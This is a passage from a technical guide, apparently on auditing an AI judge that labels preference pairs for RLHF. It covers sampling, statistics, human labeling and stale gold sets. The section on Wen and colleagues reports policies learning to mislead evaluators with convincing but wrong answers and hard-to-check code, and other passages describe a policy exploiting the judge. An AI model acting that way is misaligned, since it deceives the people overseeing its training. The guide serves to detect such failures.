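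Targeted selection can miss some faults even when the only goal is to find them. A second judge can't reveal errors that it shares with the first, as with the two safety judges on covert requests. A policy that has learned to exploit the judge will often produce pairs on which the judge is both confident and wrong. Only random selection gives those pairs the same chance of being checked as any others.

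### Prediction-powered inference

Cheap signals can also help after the labels have come in. Prediction-powered inference combines predictions for every pair with human labels for a few. To estimate judge–human agreement, the auditor would:

1. Predict, for each of the 20,000 pairs, the probability that the judge matches people. The inputs could be the judge's confidence, a second judge's pick and the difference in length. Gold labels from earlier rounds can train the predictor.
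2. Average the 20,000 predictions.
3. Have people label a random sample of pairs, and calculate the actual result minus the prediction for each one.
4. Add the mean of these differences to the average prediction.

With $f_i$ for the prediction and $n$ for the number of labels, the estimate is

$$\hat{A}_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(a_i - f_i).$$

Suppose the predictor overestimates agreement, giving 88% for confident pairs and 70% for unsure ones. Its average over the round is 84.4%. By chance, the random sample contains 150 unsure pairs instead of 120, so agreement in the sample is 77.5%, below the true 79%. The average prediction for the sampled pairs is 83.5%, which is 6 points above their actual agreement. Subtracting 6 points from 84.4% gives 78.4%, which reduces the error from 1.5 points to 0.6. The correction helps even though the predictions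 are wrong for both groups, because they are lower for unsure pairs and so partly account for the extra ones in the sample.

The correction removes the predictor's bias, whatever its source. Auditors can therefore use a predictor trained on round 3 in round 4, even if the policy has changed, as long as people label a new random sample from round 4. An out-of-date predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

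Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, use a version with a tuning weight $\lambda$, which multiplies every prediction in the formula. At $\lambda = 0$ the predictions drop out and only the human labels count. The best value for a large round is approximately

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

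In the example, true agreement differs by 30 points between the two groups but the predictions differ by only 18, so $\lambda^*$ is 30/18, or about 1.67. With that weight, the estimate from the unlucky sample becomes $77.5 + 1.67 \times (84.4 - 83.5) = 79\%$.

At the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and the actual results. In the example $\rho$ is 0.29, so the variance falls by about 9%, and 600 labels give the same precision as about 657 would without the predictions. Halving the number of labels at the same precision would require a correlation of 0.71.

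If the predictions are uncorrelated with the judge's errors, the method saves no human labels. This can happen even with a good judge. The judge's pick may predict human preferences well, but using it to predict agreement means predicting that the judge is always right. That prediction is the same for every pair, so it cancels out of the formula. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, poor predictions can even make the estimate less precise than human labels alone, because they add noise.

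The method also works with aimed samples. *Active Statistical Inference* combines the two by weighting only the prediction errors:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(a_i - f_i)\right],$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if people labeled the pair and 0 otherwise. Good predictions leave only small errors for the large weights to multiply.

### The stratified version

A predictor's accuracy may vary across pairs. Fisch and colleagues therefore divide the data into strata, apply the method in each with its own $\lambda$, and average the results, weighted by stratum size. They also allocate more labels to strata where the predictions are less accurate.

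In simulations with two strata, the stratified version did no better or worse than the ordinary version when the predictor was equally good in both. When the predictor's bias or noise differed between strata, the stratified version gave much narrower intervals, while the ordinary version was barely better than human labels alone.

Fisch and colleagues then divided real data into ten strata by the automatic rater's predictions. One dataset, Seahorse, had 2,727 summaries, each with a human judgment of whether the source document supported everything in it. When they allocated labels by the rater's confidence, 300 human labels gave about as narrow an interval as 600 labels without any predictions. On Seahorse, AttributedQA and a set of galaxy images, stratifying narrowed the interval by up to about 10 percentage points more than ordinary prediction-powered inference did.

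An audit of preference data is unlikely to save half the labels. The rater in Seahorse predicted the human label, while the auditor has to predict when the judge will be wrong, which is usually harder. The comparison was also with a plain random sample, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from the predictions or the strata.

### How much of the gain comes from sampling

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* separates the two. It used preference data from AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3, along with the 19 AttributedQA systems. People had already labeled every item, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those a method selected, and compare the method's estimate with the true average. In the main tests, each method could get labels for a quarter of the items.

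The simplest method divided the items into ten bands by automatic score, labeled a random sample from each band in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels with no correction. On the preference data, this reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the gain disappeared.

Adding a prediction-based correction to the ten bands helped very little. Even the best possible linear correction, which requires knowing all the human labels, reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. A correction fitted to the labels bought slightly increased the error on all the preference data. Without the bands, similar corrections reduced the error by about 4% to 38%. The bands and the correction mostly use the same information, so a team that has used one gains little from adding the other.

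In the invented example, too, a stratified sample fixed at 480 confident pairs and 120 unsure ones has a margin of error of ±3.1 points, the same as a random sample with the best prediction-powered correction. The stratified sample needs no predictor or tuning weight.

More elaborate sampling had a similar problem. At 250 labels per system, the robust method of mixing aimed and uniform sampling beat uniform sampling under the same procedure for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but it beat simple score bands for only four. It also controlled only the expected number of labels and went over budget in about 48% of runs. A developer who compares an aimed method only with uniform sampling may therefore choose a complex method when score bands would be enough.

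Too many bands can also increase the error. With 100 labels for HelpSteer3's four task groups, ten bands per group made 40 strata, and 30 of them received just two labels. Five bands per group gave a smaller error. The tests estimated average human preferences and answer quality, not judge–human agreement, but the auditor faces the same shortage of labels. For a category with 100 labels, two to five bands of judge confidence are enough.

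### Audits that may stop early

Since the round has to wait for the audit, the auditor may want to stop labeling as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary margins of error aren't valid in that case, because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the auditor checks the result after every 120 labels and raises an alarm the first time it differs significantly from 75%. If true agreement is exactly 75%, the chance of a false alarm over 600 labels is about 14%, not 5%. With a check after every 60 labels, it is about 19%.

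An auditor can recalculate an anytime-valid 95% interval after each label, and there is still at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true agreement.

One way to construct such an interval uses imaginary bets. To test whether agreement is 75%, the auditor imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new label at odds that would be fair if agreement were 75%. For example, her money is multiplied by 0.8 when the judge matches the human and by 1.6 when it doesn't. If agreement is 75%, the average multiplier is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 1.6 = 1$. She then can't expect a profit, and the chance that her money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. If it does reach $20, the auditor can reject 75% at the 5% level and stop. If true agreement is 60%, this typically takes about 60 labels.

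In general, to test a rate $\mu$, each label multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1 + \beta(a_i - \mu),$$

where she has to choose $\beta$ before seeing the label. In the example $\beta$ is −0.8. Repeating the test for every possible rate gives the interval, which consists of the rates at which her money has never reached $20. A bet that works well for a large drop can fail for a small one. With $\beta$ at −0.8, the gambler would usually lose money if agreement were 70%. Practical methods therefore spread the money over several bets.

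Gao and colleagues combined such bets with predictions and targeted sampling, and tested the method on how often an AI judge agrees with people, which is what an auditor wants to measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, and the researchers used signals from three cheaper models to choose which human labels to reveal. The judge agreed with people about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels on average to get an interval 0.10 wide, or about ±5 points. The best competing method, an anytime-valid version of robust sampling, needed about 1,100.

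Being able to stop at any time requires far more extra labels than the 21% saving removes. By the ordinary formula, a simple random sample with a size fixed in advance needs only about 360 labels for the same interval width at 62% agreement. The synthetic test by Gao and colleagues also shows this difference. With a budget of about 2,000 labels, their anytime-valid interval was 0.054 wide, while an interval calculated once at the end was 0.034 wide.

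For the invented pipeline, with 600 labels already paid for, a single check at the end is better. If delays would cause serious problems, the auditor can plan two checks, at 300 and 600 labels, and test each at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. Anytime-valid intervals suit an audit where labels arrive slowly and the auditor mainly fears a collapse.

All of these methods require the labels to arrive in random order. If labelers finish the easy pairs first, an early check will make the judge look more accurate than it is. Gao and colleagues assume that the population doesn't change, so the auditor should start a new interval each round. They also assume that the human labels contain no errors, which isn't true of any real gold set.

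Labeling more pairs after an alarm raises a similar problem. The first batch may have triggered the alarm partly by chance, so including it in the average with the new labels would bias the result. The auditor should judge the second batch alone.

### A simple plan for a small team

A small team should select pairs at random within each category. To spread the sample across the judge's confidence levels, it can sort a category's pairs by confidence and take every $k$th pair from a random starting point. For general chat, with 200 labels for 10,000 pairs, that means every 50th pair. Each pair then has a one-in-50 chance of selection, so the team can calculate the category's agreement without weights. The ordinary margin of error will usually be slightly too wide, which is safer than one that is too narrow.

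The team can also keep a separate pool of pairs chosen because they are likely to reveal faults. Taking 30 labels from chat and 15 each from writing and coding frees 60 for this pool and leaves 540 for the random sample, which raises the margin of error on overall agreement from ±3.8 to ±4.1 points. If all 60 are pairs like the unsure ones in the example, the team should find about 27 disagreements, compared with about 13 in a random sample of 60.

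Only about half of the pool should go to pairs on which the judge is uncertain, since the most harmful exploits may be ones on which it is confident. The rest should go to pairs that look odd for another reason, such as an unusual length gap or a phrase that has suddenly become common since the last round. The team can choose these by hunch because it doesn't use the pool to estimate agreement. Choosing pairs to correct their training labels needs a separate budget.

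The team must leave the pool's labels out of the agreement figure, even when they seem to confirm it. If the labels reveal a new fault, the team can test for it on newly labeled pairs, as with any pattern found by reading disagreements.

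## Collecting human labels that can serve as gold

Human labelers make mistakes and disagree with one another, so an auditor can sample the right pairs and still get a misleading agreement figure. A careful labeling procedure prevents some of these errors, and labeling some pairs twice gives a rough estimate of how many remain.

### The labeling protocol

1. Write down what makes a response better in each category, and give the labelers and the judge the same text.
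2. Try the criteria on a pilot batch, revise them, and then freeze them for the round.
3. Hide the judge's pick from the labelers, along with which model or version wrote each response.
4. Show the two responses in random order, independently of the order the judge saw.
5. Require a choice even when the responses seem equal.
6. Record the strength of each preference, including an option for "barely better or unsure", and a short reason.
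7. Have a second person label a random subset of the pairs without seeing the first label.
8. Calculate how often the labelers agree, and only then have a senior labeler settle the disagreements.
9. Use specialists wherever lay people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

An AI judge can disagree with human labelers because it was given different instructions, and an auditor who overlooks this might replace a judge that only needed a better prompt. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of eleven languages examine failed answers to maths problems and decide whether the model that wrote each answer had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Two people labeling the same answers agreed at a kappa of 0.659. Claude, with its original prompt, agreed with the second person at only 0.147. When Beesetty gave Claude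 the human instructions word for word, kappa rose to 0.636 on the 106 answers that both could classify.

With shared criteria, however, the audit measures how well the judge applies the criteria, not whether they match what people want. If the criteria reward long answers, labelers who follow them will too, and the audit won't reveal the problem. The auditor can check for this by asking a few people who haven't read the criteria which response they would rather have received.

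*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds expert-labeled sets. Senior experts help shape the standards, and a mostly separate group applies them. The standards stay fixed while developers tune the judge. Otherwise, developers could raise agreement by redefining a good answer to suit the judge.

Response order matters because people and judges may both favor whichever response comes first. When Yang and colleagues swapped the responses on an adversarial benchmark, even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges they tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Suppose 20% of pairs are so close that the judge and the labeler both pick the first response. They agree on all of these pairs if they see the same order, but on only half if the orders are independent. Using the same order would therefore add 10 percentage points to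 the agreement figure.

The second labeler should be a person. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) first used a language model as one of two annotators on a five-level scale, then replaced it with a human, and kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.54. The paper also reports agreement from before adjudication, since people who discuss a case can reach a consensus even when the written scale is unclear. The auditor should likewise calculate judge–human agreement from the first label on each pair in every round, because mixing in adjudicated labels would change the figure whenever the share of adjudicated pairs changed.

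In the invented pipeline, maths, coding and many safety requests need specialists. General chat is different because the auditor wants to know what ordinary users prefer. Specialists don't agree perfectly either. Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between two experts on two measures of source quality and report Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, of 0.83 and 0.69.

Screening labelers also works better for some categories than others. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) needed people to compare answers with known correct ones. They trained annotators on worked examples, then required at least 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks. In chat or writing, a test like this could exclude competent people whose taste differs from the auditor's.

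### What label errors do to the agreement figure

Suppose each pair has a truly better response. The judge picks it with probability $a$ and a labeler picks it with probability $h$. With two choices, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, agreement is

$$A_{JH} = ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

A judge that is right 85% of the time and labelers who are right 80% of the time therefore agree on $0.85 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 71\%$ of pairs. Even a perfect judge would show only 80%. If the policy's later responses are harder to assess and human accuracy falls to 70%, the same judge shows 64%:

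| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Human accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Judge–human agreement | 71% | 64% |
| Agreement between two labelers | 68% | 58% |

An auditor who sees only the third row would blame the judge. The last row points to the labelers, and the auditor can calculate it from the pairs with two labels. Two equally accurate labelers with independent errors agree on $A_{HH} = h^2 + (1-h)^2$ of pairs. Combining the two equations gives the judge's accuracy:

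$$a = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2A_{JH}-1}{\sqrt{2A_{HH}-1}}\right).$$

The table's figures give a judge accuracy of 85% in both rounds, but in practice the estimate is much less precise. With 100 double-labeled pairs, the 68% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which alone makes any judge accuracy from 79% to nearly 100% plausible. The calculation is therefore more useful for explaining a fall in agreement than for certifying a judge.

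It also depends heavily on the errors being independent. With the same accuracies of 85% and 80%, agreement would be 65% if the judge and the labelers never made mistakes on the same pair, and 95% if the labelers made every mistake the judge made. In the second case, 15% of the training labels would be wrong, and the audit would find none of them. Shared errors are likely when a response is confident, polished and wrong, because both the judge and a hurried reader may believe it.

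### More pairs or more labels per pair

Taking the majority of three labels reduces label error. If each labeler is right 80% of the time, independently, the majority is right $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%$ of the time. But the same 600 labels then cover only 200 pairs. Suppose the judge's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%:

| | 600 pairs, one label each | 200 pairs, three labels each |
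|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the fall | 71.0% (±3.6) | 77.7% (±5.8) |
| Agreement after the fall | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| Chance of detecting the fall against a fixed standard | 89% | 75% |

Collecting three labels per pair increases the measured fall from 6 points to 8, but the wider margin of error more than cancels the gain. To track the judge, the auditor should usually label more pairs once each. More labels per pair make sense when the auditor will reuse the pairs for many rounds, since any error stays in the set, or when the decision whether to hold back a category depends on a few safety pairs.

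Some pairs still need two labels, because one label per pair can't show how often people disagree. Using 100 of the 600 labels as second labels leaves 500 different pairs and raises the margin of error at 75% agreement from ±3.5 to ±3.8 points. One round's double labels are enough to estimate a rough overall disagreement rate, but the auditor has to combine several rounds to estimate the rate for each category.

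### Calculating a fair human ceiling

The human ceiling is how often labelers agree with one another. A judge that matches people on 71% of pairs is doing well if two people match each other on 68%, and badly if they match on 95%. The term is slightly misleading, because a judge can score above the ceiling.

An unfair comparison can make an AI judge look more accurate than human labelers when it isn't. Suppose the judge and three labelers are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two labelers agree on 68% of pairs, but the judge matches the majority of the three on about 74%, because a majority is more accurate than one person. Comparing each labeler with a majority that includes their own vote has the opposite effect, because it raises the labelers' agreement rate to 84%.

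Leaving one labeler out at a time puts people and the judge on the same footing:

1. Take the pairs with three labels and set one person's labels aside.
2. Measure how often that person agrees with each of the other two.
3. Measure how often the judge agrees with the same two people on the same pairs.
4. Repeat with each of the other people set aside, and average the results.

In the example, both averages are 68%. With more labelers, the majority of those remaining can replace the individual comparisons.

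Yang and colleagues made this comparison in their July 2026 audit:

| Dataset | Best judge's kappa | Human kappa |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 0.753 | 0.920 |
| Judge's Verdict | 0.620 | 0.562 |

On PandaLM, the best judge clearly did worse than people. If the two choices were equally common, the kappas correspond to about 88% agreement for the judge and 96% for people. Both figures exclude pairs that most labelers called a tie, so agreement on all pairs would probably be lower.

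The second row is poor evidence that a judge can outperform people. It comes from 200 answers scored one at a time on three levels, not from pairs. With so few answers, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, which is larger than the gap between the two kappas. The ceiling also depends on the sample. Across all 1,994 answers in the full dataset, Han and colleagues found a human kappa of 0.801. The 200 answers came from one of that dataset's six sources, which covers technical support, and may have been harder to score. The two teams may also have treated near misses differently.

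Han and colleagues tested 54 judges and found four that agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813. They call these four "super-consistent" and say the result could mean either better reliability or oversimplified judgments. The four judges' lead is at most 0.012, which is too small to settle the question.

Even if a judge really does agree with people much more often than they agree with each other, that doesn't show that the people made mistakes. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, and none of them is mistaken. Two random people will agree only 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the popular response will agree with a random person 70% of the time.

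Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, show how contested items can hide a judge's errors. They used MNLI, a dataset in which five people per item decided whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the labels with those from an older Claude model. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

| Items | Agreement between people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|
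| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to be as good as a person, but on the items where all five people agreed, it contradicted them about 11% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues also show that even random labels can seem accurate on contested items. When two people disagree, a third label drawn at random agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other.

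The split somewhat exaggerates the judge's weakness. Human agreement is 1.00 in the second row because of how the researchers chose the items, and a sixth person wouldn't have matched the other five every time. The 11% is still useful, because such cases are the least likely to be errors in the gold labels. The auditor should therefore report judge–human agreement separately for pairs that labelers agree on and pairs they don't.

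### Disagreements about taste

The formula for label errors assumes that one response is truly better. This is false for much of chat and writing, because some people want a brief answer and others want a full one. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on only about 25% of the turns, and the average kappa was 0.33. A judge making yes-or-no decisions scored 0.755 when only a plurality of people chose the human label, 0.80 when a majority did, and 0.93 when everyone did. Unclear instructions or careless work could explain part of the disagreement, so the figures don't show how much of it was due to taste.

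The auditor can partly separate taste from error by having the same people label the same pairs again a few weeks later. People who keep their choices but disagree with one another probably have different tastes. Those who often change their choices are probably guessing or working from unclear criteria.

A single gold label is misleading when users' tastes differ. Suppose that for every pair of a certain kind, 60% of users prefer the brief answer. The majority label always favors the brief answer, so a judge that always picks it scores 100% on the audit. A policy trained on its labels then learns to stop writing the fuller answers that 40% of users want, and the audit doesn't detect the problem. If each label came from one random user instead, the same judge would score 60%, which looks bad even though no judge that gives one fixed answer could do better.

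Goldfarb and colleagues call such cases "reasonable pluralism". They pass these cases to a larger group of experts, who follow the same guidelines and vote if they can't agree. A vote produces a usable label but discards the minority view, so the auditor should also store the individual votes. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends comparing AI evaluators with a range of human perspectives instead of one reference set. For an auditor, that means checking whether the AI evaluator takes the same side on most contested pairs. If it does, the developer has to decide whether the policy should favor that side, since more labels won't reveal a correct answer.

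### Can the policy make labelers less accurate?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. The model learned two tasks:

- **Reading questions:** Llama 2 7B had to choose one of two answers about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a general reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model for this task.
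- **Programming:** DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests.

Then 35 freelancers checked the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students checked the programs, with ten minutes for each. Nobody knew whether an output came from before or after training. Correctness barely improved, but the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs and made more mistakes:

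| Task | Human error rate before training | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators got worse, depending on the test, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain it either. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, and its code was harder to read. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers.

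In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the training setup. The reward models on the reading task weren't given the passages, so they couldn't reward correct answers. The code also cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound convincing.

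Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model enough of the text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward increased. They had also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. When they kept those changes but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but not all of the original result. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from Wen's team, which defends its setup by arguing that many developers cut long inputs and that people with little time can't check a long passage either.

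Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading answers, but people still judged the later outputs less accurately. For an audit, this shows that human accuracy can fall between two versions of a policy. We don't yet know how often that happens in a normal pipeline, and the evaluators judged single answers, not pairs.

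In the programming result, human accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3%. By the label-error formula, if errors were independent, a judge that stayed at 85% accuracy would have seen its agreement with the human labels fall from about 63% to 53%. If the new programs had misled the judge in the same way as the students, agreement could have stayed steady or risen.

### Criteria that change while people grade

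Labelers' standards can change even if their ability doesn't. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs while building automatic checks for them. The model had to extract names of things from tweets. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two people first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs whose entries were mostly proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

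Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". They doubt that more time would end it, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs. Their study was small and qualitative, covered one task, and doesn't show how many preference labels would change. Still, labelers who see outputs from a new policy every round are in a similar position, so their later labels may reflect a different standard from their earlier ones.

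The protocol therefore includes a pilot batch before the criteria are frozen, so that labelers can discover what the criteria missed without changing standards halfway through the gold set. If a later round requires new criteria, the auditor should also give the new text to the judge and have people relabel some earlier pairs to measure how much of any change comes from the criteria.

### Checking the labelers each round

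To detect changes in the labelers' standards, the auditor can mix about 50 old pairs in with the new ones, without telling the labelers which are old. Many labels will change even if the standards haven't. With the 80% accuracy in the earlier example, two people would disagree on about 16 of the 50 pairs. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 13 of the 16 moved toward the shorter response, the labelers have probably become less tolerant of length, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

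Old pairs can't show whether the current policy's responses are harder to judge, so the auditor needs pairs from the current round in which one response is verifiably correct and the other is not. These are easiest to find among maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with thorough tests. Labelers judge the pairs without seeing the solution, and the auditor counts how often they choose the correct response. With 50 pairs and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 11 points, so one round would reveal only a large fall in accuracy. The result also applies only to maths and coding, because tasks such as essay writing have no answer key.

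If accuracy is falling, labelers may need more time. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reading evaluators used their full three minutes on passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 10 pages), while the people who established the correct answers had no time limit. More time per label means fewer labels for the same money, so the auditor should first extend the time for categories where the verifiable pairs show a problem.

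Better tools can also help, but they have to catch the errors that labelers miss. The students could already run each program and write their own tests, yet after training they still approved nearly half of the incorrect programs. For code, the auditor should supply thorough tests, including large and unusual inputs, instead of relying on the few simple cases a labeler can write in ten minutes.

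## Recognizing a stale gold set and replacing it

Even carefully collected labels go out of date. A gold set is stale when its agreement figure no longer describes how the judge performs on the pairs that train the current policy. Five kinds of change can cause this, and each needs a different remedy:

| What changed | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of categories | Category shares differ from those in the old round | Count the categories in the current round | Reweight the old results |
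| The responses within categories | Agreement falls within a category | Label a sample of current pairs | New labels |
| The judge, through tuning on the set | Agreement is higher on the gold set than on other pairs from the same round | Label unused pairs from the old round | New pairs that developers can't see |
| The range of judges under comparison | Nearly all candidate judges get the same pairs right | Count the pairs on which they differ | Harder pairs |
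| The labeling criteria | Labelers reverse many of their old choices | Relabel some old pairs | Relabel the affected pairs |

### Comparing the old set with a fresh slice

The main test compares agreement on the old set with agreement on a fresh slice, which is a small random sample of newly labeled pairs from the current round. The same version of the judge has to label both. Suppose it matches people on 78% of 500 old pairs and 68% of 120 fresh ones. The standard error of the 10-point gap is

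$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{500} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{120}} = 0.046,$$

or 4.6 points. If true agreement were the same on both, a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time. That is evidence of staleness, although the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 19 points. With only 60 fresh pairs, the standard error is 6.3 points and the interval runs from −2 to 22, so the same gap is inconclusive.

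A test with too few fresh pairs can miss a real fall, so an inconclusive result is not a pass. With 120 fresh pairs, the auditor would detect a true fall from 78% to 68% only 58% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 230 fresh pairs, and detecting a 7-point fall that often takes about 730. No number of fresh pairs is enough to detect a 5-point fall 80% of the time, because the estimate from the 500 old pairs has a margin of error of ±3.6 points.

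It is even harder to show that an old set is still good. If agreement is 78% on both samples, ruling out a 5-point gap with a 95% interval takes about 560 fresh pairs. Those pairs are enough for a new gold set, so the auditor would hardly need the old one. A small slice, which costs about $80 to label, can therefore reveal a badly stale set but can't confirm that a set is still good.

The invented pipeline already labels 600 fresh pairs each round, so running this test takes almost no extra work. Its auditor mainly needs the result to decide whether the old pairs are still useful for comparing judges.

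A gap doesn't reveal its own cause. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, faced the same problem when image classifiers did worse on a new test set than on the old one. They split the gap into three parts. In terms of agreement, with $A$ for a measured figure and $\bar{A}$ for the true figure over all pairs in a round, the split is

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - \bar{A}_{\text{old}}) + (\bar{A}_{\text{old}} - \bar{A}_{\text{new}}) + (\bar{A}_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}}).$$

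The first term, $A_{\text{old}} - \bar{A}_{\text{old}}$, grows when developers tune the judge on the old set. The middle term is the real difference between the two rounds, and the last term is sampling error in the new set.

### When the mix of categories has changed

The mix is the cheapest cause to check because the auditor already knows the category of all 20,000 pairs. Suppose the old set of 500 was a proportional sample, and writing has since more than doubled its share:

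| Category | Old share | Current share | Agreement on the old set |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| Writing | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Coding | 15% | 15% | 78% |
| Maths | 10% | 10% | 84% |
| Safety-relevant requests | 5% | 5% | 76% |

Total agreement is 77.9% when weighted by the old shares and 75.4% when weighted by the current ones. If the judge is still as accurate as before within each category, 75.4% is the right figure for the current round, and the auditor needs no new labels. However, the margin of error rises from ±3.6 to ±4.6 points, because 100 writing pairs now carry almost half of the weight. Reweighting also can't account for a category that the old set doesn't contain.

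The change in mix explains 2.5 points of the 10-point gap. The other 7.4 points have a margin of error of about 9.6 points, so it is no longer clear that anything except the mix has changed. Auditors should reweight before concluding that the judge has a problem with the new responses.

A correction protects only against the kind of change it allows for. Landesberg and Narayan tested the error-rate formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues on Chatbot Arena pairs by varying one label's share of the human-labeled set from 30% to 70% while its share of the test data stayed near 51%. The formula's average error stayed below 0.007, as its designers had predicted. The curve-fitting method that Landesberg and Narayan prefer was off by 0.14 at either extreme. But for pairs in random order, the share of each label hardly changes, so this protection is of little use.

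### When the responses have changed

Reweighting fails when the policy's responses within a category have changed, because the judge's old error rates no longer apply. Measuring the new rates requires human labels on current pairs.

Old labels seem to lose their value faster on some tasks than on others. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained some policies with a reward model that learned only from labels on the original model's outputs, and others with a reward model that kept receiving human labels on the current policy's outputs. Labelers preferred the policy with refreshed labels 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, but preferred the two about equally for continuing a text in a given style. The experiment tested labels for training, not auditing, and the style tasks needed few labels in any case. Still, the results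 are a reason to test each category for staleness instead of assuming the whole set goes stale at the same rate.

Total agreement can also stay the same while the judge gets worse on some pairs and better on others. The overall gap is a weighted sum of the gaps in each subgroup,

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{fresh}} = \sum_h W_h\,(A_{h,\text{old}} - A_{h,\text{fresh}}),$$

and a positive gap in one can cancel a negative gap in another. Suppose that in the old set the judge matched people on 78% of pairs whether it chose the longer response or the shorter one. In the fresh slice of 120, it chose the longer response on 72 pairs and matched people on 70% of them. It chose the shorter response on 48 pairs and matched people on 90%. Total agreement is still 78%, so the set passes the main test, even though the judge now clearly overrates length.

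Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the data into ten bands by judge score for their version of the test and checking each one. With 120 labels, each band has only 12, so the margin of error is about ±25 points at 75% agreement. Two large groups work better in a small slice. The 20-point difference between longer and shorter choices is almost three standard errors, so 120 labels are enough to detect it. As with strata, the auditor has to choose the groups in advance.

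### Warnings that need no labels

Several inexpensive checks can show, without new labels, that the policy's output has changed. One is to train a classifier to distinguish old pairs from current ones and test it on pairs it hasn't seen. If its accuracy is no better than 50%, the test has detected no difference.

The classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of harm, though. Two versions of a policy may be easy to tell apart only because they use different opening phrases, which doesn't affect the judge. But suppose 3% of current pairs contain an invented rule that leads the judge to the wrong label, and the rest look like the old ones. Even the best possible classifier would then reach only 51.5% accuracy, but the round would contain 600 wrong labels. The classifier is more useful for choosing which pairs the auditor should read. An exploit of that kind should show up in the 50 pairs it scores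 as most likely to be new.

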